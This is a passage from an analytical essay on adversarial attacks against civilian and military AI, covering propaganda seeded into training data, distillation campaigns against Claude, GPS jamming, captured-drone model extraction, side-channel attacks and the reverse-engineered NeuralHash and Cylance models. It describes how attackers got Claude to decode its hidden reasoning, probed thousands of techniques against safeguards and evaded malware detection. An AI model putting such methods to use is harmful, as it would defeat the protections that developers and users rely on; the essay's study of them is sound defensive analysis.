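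A chatbot repeating propaganda doesn't prove that anyone targeted it. Lawfare describes "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for an unusual phrase may find mostly propaganda because only propagandists have used it. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes that hostile states may exploit these gaps, but the chatbot's answer will look the same whether or not they did.

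DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined training data instead of answers. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. The archive held roughly 40,000 English-language pages from the network by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. One monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in the same release, they would make up only

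40,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 0.002 percent.

They could still make up a large share of the text a model processes about an obscure subject, and a small number of documents can sometimes change a model's behaviour.

DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had memorised propaganda. It gave the model an article's opening sentence and checked whether the model continued the article word for word. This could not settle the question for the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. When tested on older propaganda, the model almost exactly reproduced an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. But it reproduced nothing from a Russian site called Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

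Articles from a Chinese propaganda operation called Glassbridge often failed to get into Common Crawl's archive. The sites loaded them with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive saved empty pages. DFRLab concludes that success varies greatly, often by chance. Even the RT result shows only that the model had memorised the text, and a chatbot built on that model might still call the claim false if asked.

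The Pravda network therefore shows that an opponent with apparent state support can aim an enormous amount of content at civilian AI, but not that doing so works reliably. Its methods also look more like spamming than espionage.

### Who is copying American models?

In *distillation*, developers train one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but US companies object when competitors secretly distill their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

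By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese companies and published counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
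| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

A high volume of attacks is not a sign of a military-grade opponent. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which is a huge number for one organisation but far fewer than the card tests that Stripe blocked each day at the peak of the 2022 wave.

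Most of these exchanges were not attempts to make Claude make mistakes, since someone who wants to train a model on Claude's answers needs those answers to be good. The adversarial pressure was mainly on the systems that detect fraudulent accounts and on the safeguards that hide Claude's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

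The attacks on hidden reasoning were more inventive. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another company sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer searched for good words in much the same way, but these attackers were large companies targeting a frontier model.

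The extent of the Chinese state's involvement is unclear. The strongest official statement is in an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can be aware of a campaign without ordering or funding it. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies and does not allege that the state directed them.

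Some of Anthropic's findings are evidence against close state control. Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, including surveillance data from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek did the same with requests from engineers building a system for Chinese police, and with others that exposed working login details for a Russian government database. An intelligence service in charge of these campaigns would have had good reason to keep such data away from an American company. But large governments are often badly coordinated, so the leaks don't rule out official support.

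The companies' behaviour also fits a commercial motive. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but the model's safeguards hindered the attempt. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker, much as a card thief might switch to a bank with weaker security.

Alibaba denied the allegations, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Anthropic has an interest too, since it competes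 with these companies. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where illicit copying ends and standard practice begins.

The US advisory contains at least one error, so readers should be cautious about its details. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The error doesn't undermine the advisory's general finding, which several AI companies support with their own evidence.

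Some copying involves no attack on AI. SenseTime, for example, paid data vendors for records of other people's conversations with Claude. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks.

The suspected Russian spies stole something with a clearer military use. They took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. That knowledge could help an army design camouflage against the drone. The spies got it by attacking a manufacturer, so attackers can reach military AI through a company's office network.

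### Airliners in the path of military jamming

States also interfere with civilian satellite navigation, often on a large scale. Military and civilian machines both use navigation as an input, so this interference shows how far military attacks can spread, although a GPS receiver is not an AI system.

IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the international airlines' association, counts how often aircraft lose the GPS signal.

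| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate doubled in four years but barely rose in the last of those years. Rediff's *GPS Interference* cites another IATA estimate, which puts the 2025 figure at 59. IATA figures in Travel Industry Today's *HOW SAFE IS AIR TRAVEL?* show that reports of spoofing, which may not register as a lost signal, rose by 193 percent between 2023 and 2025, while reports of jamming rose by 67 percent.

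Other counts differ widely. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a regional report from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024. That is 0.77 per 1,000 flights, about a seventieth of IATA's rate for 2024. A separate working group estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in one month of 2024, nearly four times the 10,497 spoofing events ICAO's report counted over 21 months. The counts cover different regions and use different methods, but the gap suggests that many incidents are never officially reported.

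An IATA official quoted by Rediff says that the interference began in the Middle East, reached Eastern Europe with the war in Ukraine and now affects India, other parts of Asia and Venezuela. BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reports hundreds of disruptions in Latvian airspace. On 9 November 2026, interference affected aviation in the Netherlands, and RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) names a Russian naval ship as the suspected source. RNTF campaigns for more resilient navigation, which gives it a reason to draw attention to such incidents.

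Jamming and spoofing also affect ships. RNTF's *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026) reports that marine insurers are increasingly concerned. A ship that receives a false position can run aground or hit another ship, and one accident could cost an insurer far more than thousands of delayed flights.

Armies jam and spoof satellite signals to stop drones and missiles. Civilian aircraft rely on the same open signals, so these figures do not show that anyone is trying to bring down airliners, and much of the interference is probably a side effect. If so, an airliner near a war zone faces little adversarial pressure, even though its receiver may pick up the same false signal as a military drone. But engineers who design a civilian delivery drone have to prepare for that signal whether or not anyone means to attack the drone.

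Some interference with civilian aviation is not a by-product of war. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from the US government auditors at GAO, treats several cases of spoofing and jamming as cyberattacks on air travel that delayed flights and put safety at risk. So Scharre's contrast between weapons and airliners is weaker than it was in 2016, though an airliner's crew can still use other instruments or ask a controller for help.

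### When an army uses a commercial model

A commercial model may have both civilian and military users. The Next Web reported in June 2026 on Claude's possible role in the war with Iran, where American forces used a targeting system, Maven, that reportedly ran the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human made the final decision on strikes.

Other armies use Claude without permission. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Chinese military researchers used it to write 16 tools for suppressing Taiwan's air defences and to draft anti-torpedo specifications. Opposing armies could therefore rely on versions of the same model.

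This gives a state a military reason to study a civilian product. If Maven runs a version of a model that the public can also use, an enemy can send the public version as many test inputs as it can afford. Attacks that work on the public version may also *transfer* to the military one. A distilled copy could also help the enemy, which would have white-box access to the copy and could develop attacks on it before trying them on the military version.

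An attack that works on a public chatbot may not work on a military version of the same model. An army can run its version on a closed network, with different instructions and extra filters. An enemy cannot type messages into a targeting system, and has to get misleading material into the reports or images that the system processes. There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone transferring an attack from a public chatbot to a military system.

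Sharing a model also has a defensive benefit. Millions of members of the public try to make chatbots misbehave, and developers can fix the weaknesses they find before an enemy uses them in war. A model built only for an army would get far less of this testing. But the public won't find weaknesses that appear only with military data, and a state that discovers one has good reason to keep it secret.

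When an army uses a commercial model, the same hostile government may attack the same parameters in both civilian and military settings. This is the best case for the view that civilian and military adversaries have merged, but the attacker's access to the model and what it hopes to gain still differ.

### Do states hold back in peacetime?

The same state may put different pressure on civilian and military systems. In peacetime, states usually want access, secrets or influence and avoid open destruction, whereas an enemy in war may want the system to fail. The suspected Russian spies suppressed read receipts on hijacked WhatsApp accounts so that the owners wouldn't notice anyone reading their messages. Those accounts were useful only as long as they kept working. Likewise, companies that distill Claude need it to answer well, and propaganda in a chatbot's answers has little influence if nobody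 trusts the chatbot.

However, a quiet attacker may press some systems harder than a destructive one. Someone who wants to read a ministry's email for a year must avoid detection every day. If software has a 1 percent chance of noticing the intruder each day, and the days are independent, the chance of lasting a year is only

0.99^365 ≈ 2.6 percent.

To have an even chance of staying undetected, the spy must keep the daily risk of detection below about 0.2 percent. A saboteur who needs only one day on the network could accept a much higher risk. The spy's restraint therefore reduces pressure on the systems the spy wants to keep running, but can increase pressure on AI that looks for intruders.

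It also matters whether states hold back by choice or because they can't do more. The Russian group took over the central account server of a North African government authority and copied its full credential database, including more than 300,000 national identity records. With that much control, the hackers could probably have caused serious disruption, so their restraint looks like a choice. They may have had no reason to harm that country.

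States have already shown that they can disrupt satellite navigation, and the number of affected flights suggests that they show little restraint when a military purpose is at stake. The Pravda network doesn't seem to be holding back either, since it publishes on a vast scale. Its uneven results seem to reflect limited ability more than restraint.

There is less evidence about the case that matters most for civilian AI, a state attack that makes a bank's fraud detector or a power grid's control software fail on a large scale. No such attack on a machine-learning system appears to be publicly known. States may lack the ability, fear retaliation, or be saving the ability for a war. An attack may also have succeeded, with the operator blaming an ordinary fault.

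If states are choosing to hold back, peacetime records understate the attacks civilian AI would face in a war. A bank that has been attacked only by thieves and spies, for example, can't infer from its past losses how it would fare in wartime. If states instead lack the ability to do more, the same records are a better guide, at least until the attackers improve.

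## What does an opponent gain by capturing a drone or a weapon?

An army that sends AI-guided drones over enemy territory will lose some of them there, and the enemy can then take them apart. At best for the enemy, this gives them white-box access to the model on board. Spies can sometimes get the same access by hacking a manufacturer, but a crashed drone can provide it without any hacking.

### From the wreck to a working attack

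A drone that finds targets without a radio link has to carry everything it needs, including the model and its parameters, the software that turns a detection into a steering command, the camera's settings, and some description of the mission, such as target types or pictures of the route. The training data can stay with the developer. A drone may also hold a reserve mode, so an army that wants to keep that mode secret has good reason not to load it until war comes.

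To fool other drones with a captured model, the enemy needs the drone's storage to survive the crash and any explosion, and its engineers must be able to read the parameters. They then need a way to turn what they learn into paint, heat or reflections that work outdoors. RAND designed its patches with white-box access, and they still failed above about 100 feet. The army that lost the drone must also keep using the same model, or one similar enough for the attack to transfer.

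With cheap drones, the storage is the easiest part, because the enemy needs only one lucky crash. Suppose that one drone in 200 comes down with its storage intact. If an army launches 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3 percent.

Capturing many copies of a drone or weapon helps an opponent much less with reading the parameters. If the developer encrypted them well, they may be as hard to read with a thousand wrecks as with one.

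A captured model also becomes outdated. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that target-recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data as opponents get better at evading them.

A captured device that still runs may be useful even if the opponent can't read its parameters. Engineers can show its camera a series of painted trucks and watch which ones it steers towards, much as a spammer learns from test messages. Zhang and colleagues describe FAKEBOB, an attack on voice recognition that needs only the model's outputs. It succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through the air, but they caution that researchers typically run such tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

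### What is the model worth to an attacker?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier labelled 73 percent of new pictures correctly. They then attacked the classifier, assuming five different levels of knowledge about it. Attackers who lacked its parameters trained a stand-in model, calculated their attack on that, and relied on the attack also working on the original.

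Every attack used the fast gradient sign method. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel a little in that direction.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack | Fall from 73 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither training data nor architecture (black-box) | 18% | 55 points |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 points |
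| Architecture only | 15% | 58 points |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 points |
| The model itself, with its parameters (white-box) | 8% | 65 points |

The architecture is the arrangement of the model's layers, without the parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Full access lowered accuracy by only 10 points more than no access did. An attacker who had the training data and the architecture, but not the parameters, caused 8 points of that extra drop. A spy who copies a developer's files could therefore get most of the benefit of a capture before the drone flies.

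The difference between 15 and 16 percent is too small to show whether data or architecture matters more. The researchers attacked 10,000 pictures, which keeps the sampling error below one percentage point, but retraining the models might have shifted the results by more than that. It is also unclear how badly the attacker who didn't know the architecture guessed it. In its main text, RAND gives the classifier 64 hidden layers and the attacker's stand-in 32, but in a note it calls the classifier a simple three-layer network.

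The black-box attack had already brought the classifier's accuracy close to 10 percent, the rate expected from random guessing among ten equally common categories. That left little room for white-box access to lower it further, so the comparison doesn't show that capturing a model is of little use.

The black-box attacker also started with an advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the stand-in may have closely resembled its target. When they blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent. An enemy who has never seen what a drone's thermal camera records might build a much worse stand-in, and having the drone's own parameters would then improve the attack by more than 10 points.

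The result is also harder to apply to a battlefield because the model had no defences and the attackers could change every pixel digitally, whereas a soldier can change only what is in front of the camera. Distance and haze may also spoil fine adjustments that depend on exact parameters, which would make those parameters less valuable. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the US Defense Department repeat the test on models it actually uses. The department does not appear to have published such a test.

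### Keeping spare models

An army that knows the enemy has its model can switch to another. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this defence that they call shelved models. The developer splits the training data into several parts and trains a separate model on each. The army uses one and keeps the rest in reserve. Switching to a reserve model after a theft turns the enemy's white-box attack into a weaker black-box one.

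The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Under the black-box attack, a single model trained on all the data was right 18 percent of the time, but when the researchers split the data three ways, the models were right only 10 to 12 percent.

These figures give a rough idea of when the defence pays. Let *s* be the share of attacks that come from an enemy who has stolen the model in use. A single model then averages 18 − 10*s* percent, because it scores 18 against the other attackers and 8 against the thief. A shelf of three averages about 11 percent throughout, if the army notices every theft at once. The shelf is better only when

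18 − 10*s* < 11, or *s* > 0.7.

With the full range of 10 to 12 percent, the threshold lies between 60 and 80 percent. This fits RAND's conclusion that spare models may be advisable only when a white-box attack is very likely. The calculation overstates the benefit of spare models because it leaves out the additional mistakes that models trained on less data usually make even when nobody is attacking them.

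The army might give up less accuracy by training a replacement on all the data after a theft. The stolen model would then be a stand-in with the same data and architecture as the new one, as in the fourth row of the table, where accuracy was 10 percent. That is about as good as the result for a replacement kept on the shelf, and the army would have kept its stronger model until the theft. But a classifier that is right 10 percent of the time isn't worth using, so switching models would have to work much better on a real system than it did here.

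Zhang and colleagues also tried scrambling the pixels of each picture before the model saw it, in a way that would be hard for an attacker to copy. This made the attacks much less effective but cut the model's accuracy by 20 percent. The defense is better suited to an opponent who has stolen training data than to one who has captured a drone, because the drone has to carry the scrambling software.

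### Encryption and erasure

Whether a captor can read the parameters depends on how the developer stored them. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) tested this on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier. Jetsons are small computers for robots and cameras, and investigators have found a newer type, the Orin, in several Russian weapons. On a Jetson, the main processor and the part that runs the AI share memory, so a user with administrator rights could locate the parameters of three small models and copy every byte without exploiting a software flaw. A captor would still need a running device and those rights, unless permanent storage also held an unencrypted copy.

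Encrypting the stored file is not enough to prevent this, because an ordinary system decrypts the parameters into shared memory when it runs the model. Naskar proposes a circuit that decrypts them only as they enter the AI processor, and estimates that this would reduce memory speed by 1.6 percent of its theoretical maximum. Nobody has built the circuit yet, so the estimate combines measurements on existing hardware with calculation. The proposal assumes that the attacker does not cut the chip open, disturb it to cause faults, or measure its power use, but a state laboratory that had a captured drone for a few months could try all three.

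A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, so it can reveal information about them. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who records power use over many runs of a neural network and uses the recordings to work out its parameters. With noise-free recordings, the attacker needed 5,000 runs to make a copy of a small eight-layer network that was about as accurate as the original. An 11-layer network took 20,000 runs, and 200,000 were not enough for one with 21 layers. When the researchers added realistic noise, 12 million runs revealed 34 percent of the parameters in the first layer of another network and less than 2 percent of those in the second layer. Recovering a full model this way remains an unsolved problem.

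An attacker may not need the full model, though. Qaiss and colleagues also kept the layers they had copied and retrained the rest. The more layers they had copied, the better their attacks transferred to the original, so a wreck could still be useful even if only part of its model is readable.

The encryption key may be an easier target than the parameters. In the same noise-free simulation, an attacker needed fewer than ten runs to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method. Real measurements are noisier, and designers can shield the circuit that handles the key, but an opponent who recovers the key can decrypt even a well-encrypted model.

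A weapon can also erase its data. If the storage is encrypted, deleting the key makes the data unreadable and is much faster than wiping everything. But something has to trigger the deletion, and a crash may cut the power first. An oversensitive trigger could disable a working weapon in flight. Engineers can remove the need for a trigger by keeping the key only in memory that empties when the power fails, but soldiers then have to load the key before every launch. There appear to be no public figures on how often these measures have worked on lost weapons.

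### What captors have reported

The best-known captured drone is the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance aircraft that came down in Iran in December 2011. Iran said it had shot the drone down, and four days later Iranian television showed an almost intact airframe, according to AIN's *Iran Claims Shootdown of Stealthy U.S. Drone* (2011). NATO's force in Afghanistan said only that operators had lost control of an unarmed drone. The United States has never confirmed whether the drone malfunctioned or Iran brought it down, according to The Iran Primer's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?*

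In April 2012 General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of Iran's Revolutionary Guard said his experts had broken the codes of the downed American stealth drone. As proof, he said it had gone to Kandahar in November 2010 and to Los Angeles that December for sensor tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012). He also said it had spied on Osama bin Laden's hideout, The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess* reports. American officials doubted that Iran could extract much, because the drone had technology to limit the intelligence it stored, according to GlobalPost's *Iran says it ‘cracked’ codes of downed American stealth drone*.

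Associated Press (2012) reported that Hajizadeh announced in December 2012 that Iran had decoded all the drone's data. He had already claimed "unlimited intelligence" about the drone in April. Even if everything he said was true, he was describing flight and maintenance records. None of these claims concerned a trained recognition model, and there is no public evidence that Iran used the drone's software to deceive another drone. Industry sources told USNI News that the copies Iran displayed were cheap mockups (*Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake*).

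The war in Ukraine has produced many more finds that involve AI, but most have revealed only the hardware. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that searches for targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that its computer was a Chinese product built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin. UNITED24 Media reported that an Orin was found in a downed Shahed the same month. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced another in a new cruise missile. By November, investigators had found the module in several types of Russian weapon, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026).

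An Orin is a general-purpose computer, so finding one doesn't reveal what it was running. Ukrainian intelligence says only that the module in the missile "may indicate" the use of AI. Several weapons may also use the same module without sharing a model. But if they do share one, recovering it from a single wreck could expose all of them.

Investigators learned more from the drones that Russia sent against Zaporizhzhia in 2026. On 6 July, one exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and some failed to explode and stayed largely intact, according to Meduza (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian officials said that the Orin's data was unencrypted. Experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read code that showed which kinds of target it would attack. Developers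 had reportedly trained the drone to recognise propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

This is the closest public case to a captured model. Experts who could read the code could probably have copied the parameters too, but neither account reports that they did, or that anyone used the parameters to design an attack. The target list may be more useful to defenders than the parameters. Once they know that a drone looks for propane tanks, they can cover the real ones or set out dummies without using the parameters at all. The terrain images could help them predict the drone's route.

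A downed drone can also reveal weaknesses outside its AI model. UNITED24 Media reports that a note found in a Shahed drew attention to drones that connect to Ukrainian mobile networks and take commands through bots on Telegram, a messaging app. Defenders who know this can try to cut the connection.

### Civilian models that anyone can take apart

An attacker can get a working copy of some civilian AI models by buying a device that runs them, rather than having to capture one. Developers increasingly put models on phones, cameras and cars because this is faster than sending data to a distant server and keeps private data on the device.

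Apple's NeuralHash is a well-documented example. In August 2021, Apple was preparing to check photos bound for iCloud against known images of child sexual abuse. The NeuralHash model turned each picture into a short fingerprint, so that similar pictures would match. A pseudonymous developer found the model in iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's operating system that Apple had already released. According to the developer's announcement, which iHorseHead reposted on a MacRumors forum, Apple had hidden the model under disguised names. The developer still exported it and rebuilt the whole algorithm to run on an ordinary computer.

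*Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (MacRumors, 2021) reports that another user soon produced a collision, two different pictures with the same fingerprint. A collision is a step towards a deliberate false positive. In *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, Schneier (2021) expected that people would next produce harmless pictures that the system would classify as forbidden, and criticised Apple for neglecting how opponents might exploit the system as a whole. He also cited early tests in which the fingerprint survived resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation, which suggests that cropping or rotating a forbidden picture is an easy way to cause a false negative.

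Apple replied that this was not the version it planned to use. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, called the collision unsurprising and of little consequence. Apple also planned to have people review matches, so a collision alone would not have led to an accusation. Apple dropped the project in 2022, so attackers never encountered the final version in use. As with the Zaporizhzhia drones, extracting the software did not amount to defeating a working system.

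An attack on the antivirus product Cylance in 2019 came closer to that. Its model ran on customers' computers, and researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reverse-engineered it. The product was biased toward rating files as safe if they resembled a particular video game. When the researchers added text from the game to malicious programs, Cylance often rated them as safe. This is much like the good-word attack on spam filters, except that the researchers found the good words by studying the product. Unlike a patch on a truck, the added text did not have to work in bad weather or from a distance.

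Attackers don't need to extract the parameters of an open-weight model because the developer publishes them, as Google did with the model that sorts Gmail's attachments. Many companies build services on open-weight models, and anyone attacking such a service can practise on the same model or a closely related one. (Retraining a downloaded model to answer forbidden questions is different, because it changes the user's own copy and doesn't deceive anyone's working system.) Likewise, if an army builds its target recognition on a published model, the enemy has a good substitute to practise on before it captures a drone.

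White-box exposure depends mostly on where a model runs, so it also affects civilian AI. A bank's fraud detector and an army's planning software both run on guarded servers, so an opponent has to break in to get the model or, if the service answers queries, train an imitation on its answers. Attack drones and phones both store their models on the device, which an opponent can get hold of.

The phone is more exposed than the drone in most respects. Its owner has an undamaged, working device, can legally buy another, and receives each new version of the model through software updates, while the enemy has to wait for another drone to come down. But the enemy has more money and laboratories that few phone owners could match, and an army may never learn which of its lost drones the enemy recovered intact.

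## How much of the input does the opponent shape?

Knowing a model's parameters doesn't help opponents who can't influence its input. Military AI may differ in kind from civilian AI, because the enemy shapes most of a targeting system's input. The enemy owns the vehicles, chooses where to park them and decides what else to leave in the field. On this view, a civilian system receives mostly genuine input with a little fraud mixed in.

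One way to test this is to calculate a share:

share = inputs that someone altered or created to mislead the system ÷ all inputs.

Military AI faces a different kind of adversarial pressure from civilian AI only if opponents shape a large share of the input to every combat system and to no civilian system, or if the usual defences stop working at some share that only military systems reach.

### Email, websites, payments and drone raids

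Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, estimates how much email is spam. *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), from the security company Imperva, estimates how much web traffic comes from bots, programs that visit websites automatically. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* gives the same study's figure for malicious bots. AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* covers card fraud in Australia, and Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* covers it worldwide. On the military side, Anokhin separates decoys from armed drones in Russia's attacks on Ukraine.

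| Input | Period | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 2025 | 45% | Spam of every kind |
| Web traffic | 2025 | 53% | All bots |
| Web traffic | 2025 | 40% | Malicious bots |
| Card spending, Australia | 2025 financial year | 0.07% | Money lost to fraud |
| Card spending, worldwide | 2024 | 0.06% | Money lost to fraud |
| Russian drones | 2025 | 41% | Decoys |
| Russian drones, one attack | 5–6 December 2025 | 54% | Decoys |

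Spam makes up about the same share of the world's email as decoys do of Russia's drones. Deception is rarer in payments than on the battlefield, but not in email or on websites.

None of these figures is exactly the share defined above. Kaspersky counts all unsolicited email as spam, including plain advertisements written without any attempt to mislead readers or get past a filter. The share of email that someone wrote or altered to deceive is therefore below 45 percent, perhaps far below.

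Estimates of bot traffic vary by source. According to Fortune (2026), the internet company Cloudflare found that bots made 57.5 percent of requests for web pages in June 2026, the month they overtook people. Thales, the French company behind the Bad Bot Report, says bots overtook people in 2023. No company sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to measure bots. Many bots are also harmless, such as a search engine's crawler that identifies itself. The 40 percent figure for malicious bots is a closer measure of how much of the input opponents shape, but good and bad bots use similar channels, so the figure depends on how well Thales can tell them apart, and it is too low if some bots successfully pose as people.

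The fraud figures are probably too low because they count only the money that thieves got away with. British banks stop about 70 percent of unauthorised fraud by value. If banks elsewhere do as well, attempted fraud in Australia would come to

0.07 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.23 percent of spending.

This is still a share of the money, whereas a fraud detector classifies individual payments. An 88-cent card test hardly affects the total value, but it counts as much as any other payment for the detector. In a wave of card testing, the share of fraudulent payments could be many times the share of fraudulent money.

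There appears to be no published figure for the share of social media posts designed to fool moderation software. Platforms usually count posts that broke a rule, or how often people saw them, but many people break rules without trying to fool the software. Even for the Christchurch video, nobody knows how many uploaders meant to evade detection.

The drone figure for 2025 is partly extrapolated. For January to August, before Ukraine published separate figures, Anokhin's estimates all assume that 59 percent of the drones were armed, which is also the average for the months with official figures. That share may have changed since. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports that decoys made up about 30 to 40 percent of launches in May 2026. Owl Insight, an anonymous analyst, thinks Russia very likely used few decoys in November, but gives no count. If Owl Insight is right, the share of decoys in drone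 raids is now well below the share of spam in email.

The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because Kaspersky divides spam by all email, including legitimate messages, while Anokhin divides decoys by only the drones that Russia launched. A Ukrainian radar also picks up birds, friendly drones and other harmless objects. If it tracked one harmless object for every Russian drone, decoys would make up about 20 percent of its input instead of 41. If Kaspersky counted only what spammers sent, as Anokhin counts only what Russia launched, the share of spam would be 100 percent.

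### Does hiding count?

An enemy that hides without using decoys also shapes the input. Suppose a drone takes 10,000 pictures of a valley. Ten show real guns under camouflage nets, ten show dummy guns, and the other 9,980 show empty fields. If only the dummies count, the enemy has shaped 0.1 percent of the pictures. If the nets count too, the share is 0.2 percent. Among the 20 pictures that show a real or dummy gun, the share is 100 percent. Arguably, the enemy shaped all 10,000 pictures, because it decided to leave the other fields empty.

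That last count includes too much, since the same reasoning would imply that a thief shapes every honest payment by not making it. The nets do count, because soldiers put them up to mislead observers. By the same standard, a stolen-card payment also counts when the thief keeps it small to resemble the cardholder's usual shopping.

The background distinguishes military from civilian systems better than the 20 pictures that matter, because an army can alter the background and a thief mostly can't. In the valley, the enemy shapes everything important in the system's input, but the same is true of a spam filter, because spammers write all the spam.

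Successful hiding also makes the share harder to measure, because analysts undercount the misleading input. If nobody ever notices the guns under the nets, an analyst who reviews the pictures afterwards will find ten misleading ones instead of 20.

### Why rare fraud is hard to catch

It may seem obvious that a system is under more pressure when more of its input is bad. But a small share can be the harder case. Consider a detector that catches 99 percent of bad inputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. If *s* is the share of bad inputs, the proportion of its alarms that are right is

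0.99*s* ÷ [0.99*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*)].

Here is what happens when the detector examines 100,000 inputs.

| | 45% of inputs are bad | 0.1% of inputs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad inputs | 45,000 | 100 |
| Bad inputs caught | 44,550 | 99 |
| Bad inputs missed | 450 | 1 |
| Good inputs wrongly flagged | 550 | 999 |
| Alarms that are right | 99% | 9% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but when bad inputs are rare, a 1 percent error rate on good inputs produces ten false alarms for every real one. To make the alarms as reliable as in the first case, engineers would have to cut that error rate to about one in 80,000. A bank that checks payments is much closer to the second column than the first, so its large number of honest customers makes its job harder.

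However, when the opponent shapes the larger share of the input, 450 bad inputs get through instead of one. Which case is worse depends on whether a miss or a false alarm does more damage.

Suppose Ukraine had used software with these error rates to identify decoys so that crews could ignore them. About 32,000 of Russia's drones were armed in 2025, and the software would have labelled 1 percent of them, or roughly 320, as decoys, which is almost one a day. These mistakes would be far more dangerous than blocking an honest payment. They would also be harder to correct, because a bank can text a customer to check a flagged payment, but a crew can't check a drone that way.

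Rare targets are a problem for armies too. If the same detector searched the 10,000 pictures of the valley for guns and dummies, it would find nearly all 20 but also flag about 100 empty fields. Only about one alarm in six would be correct, even though the enemy had done nothing to cause the false ones.

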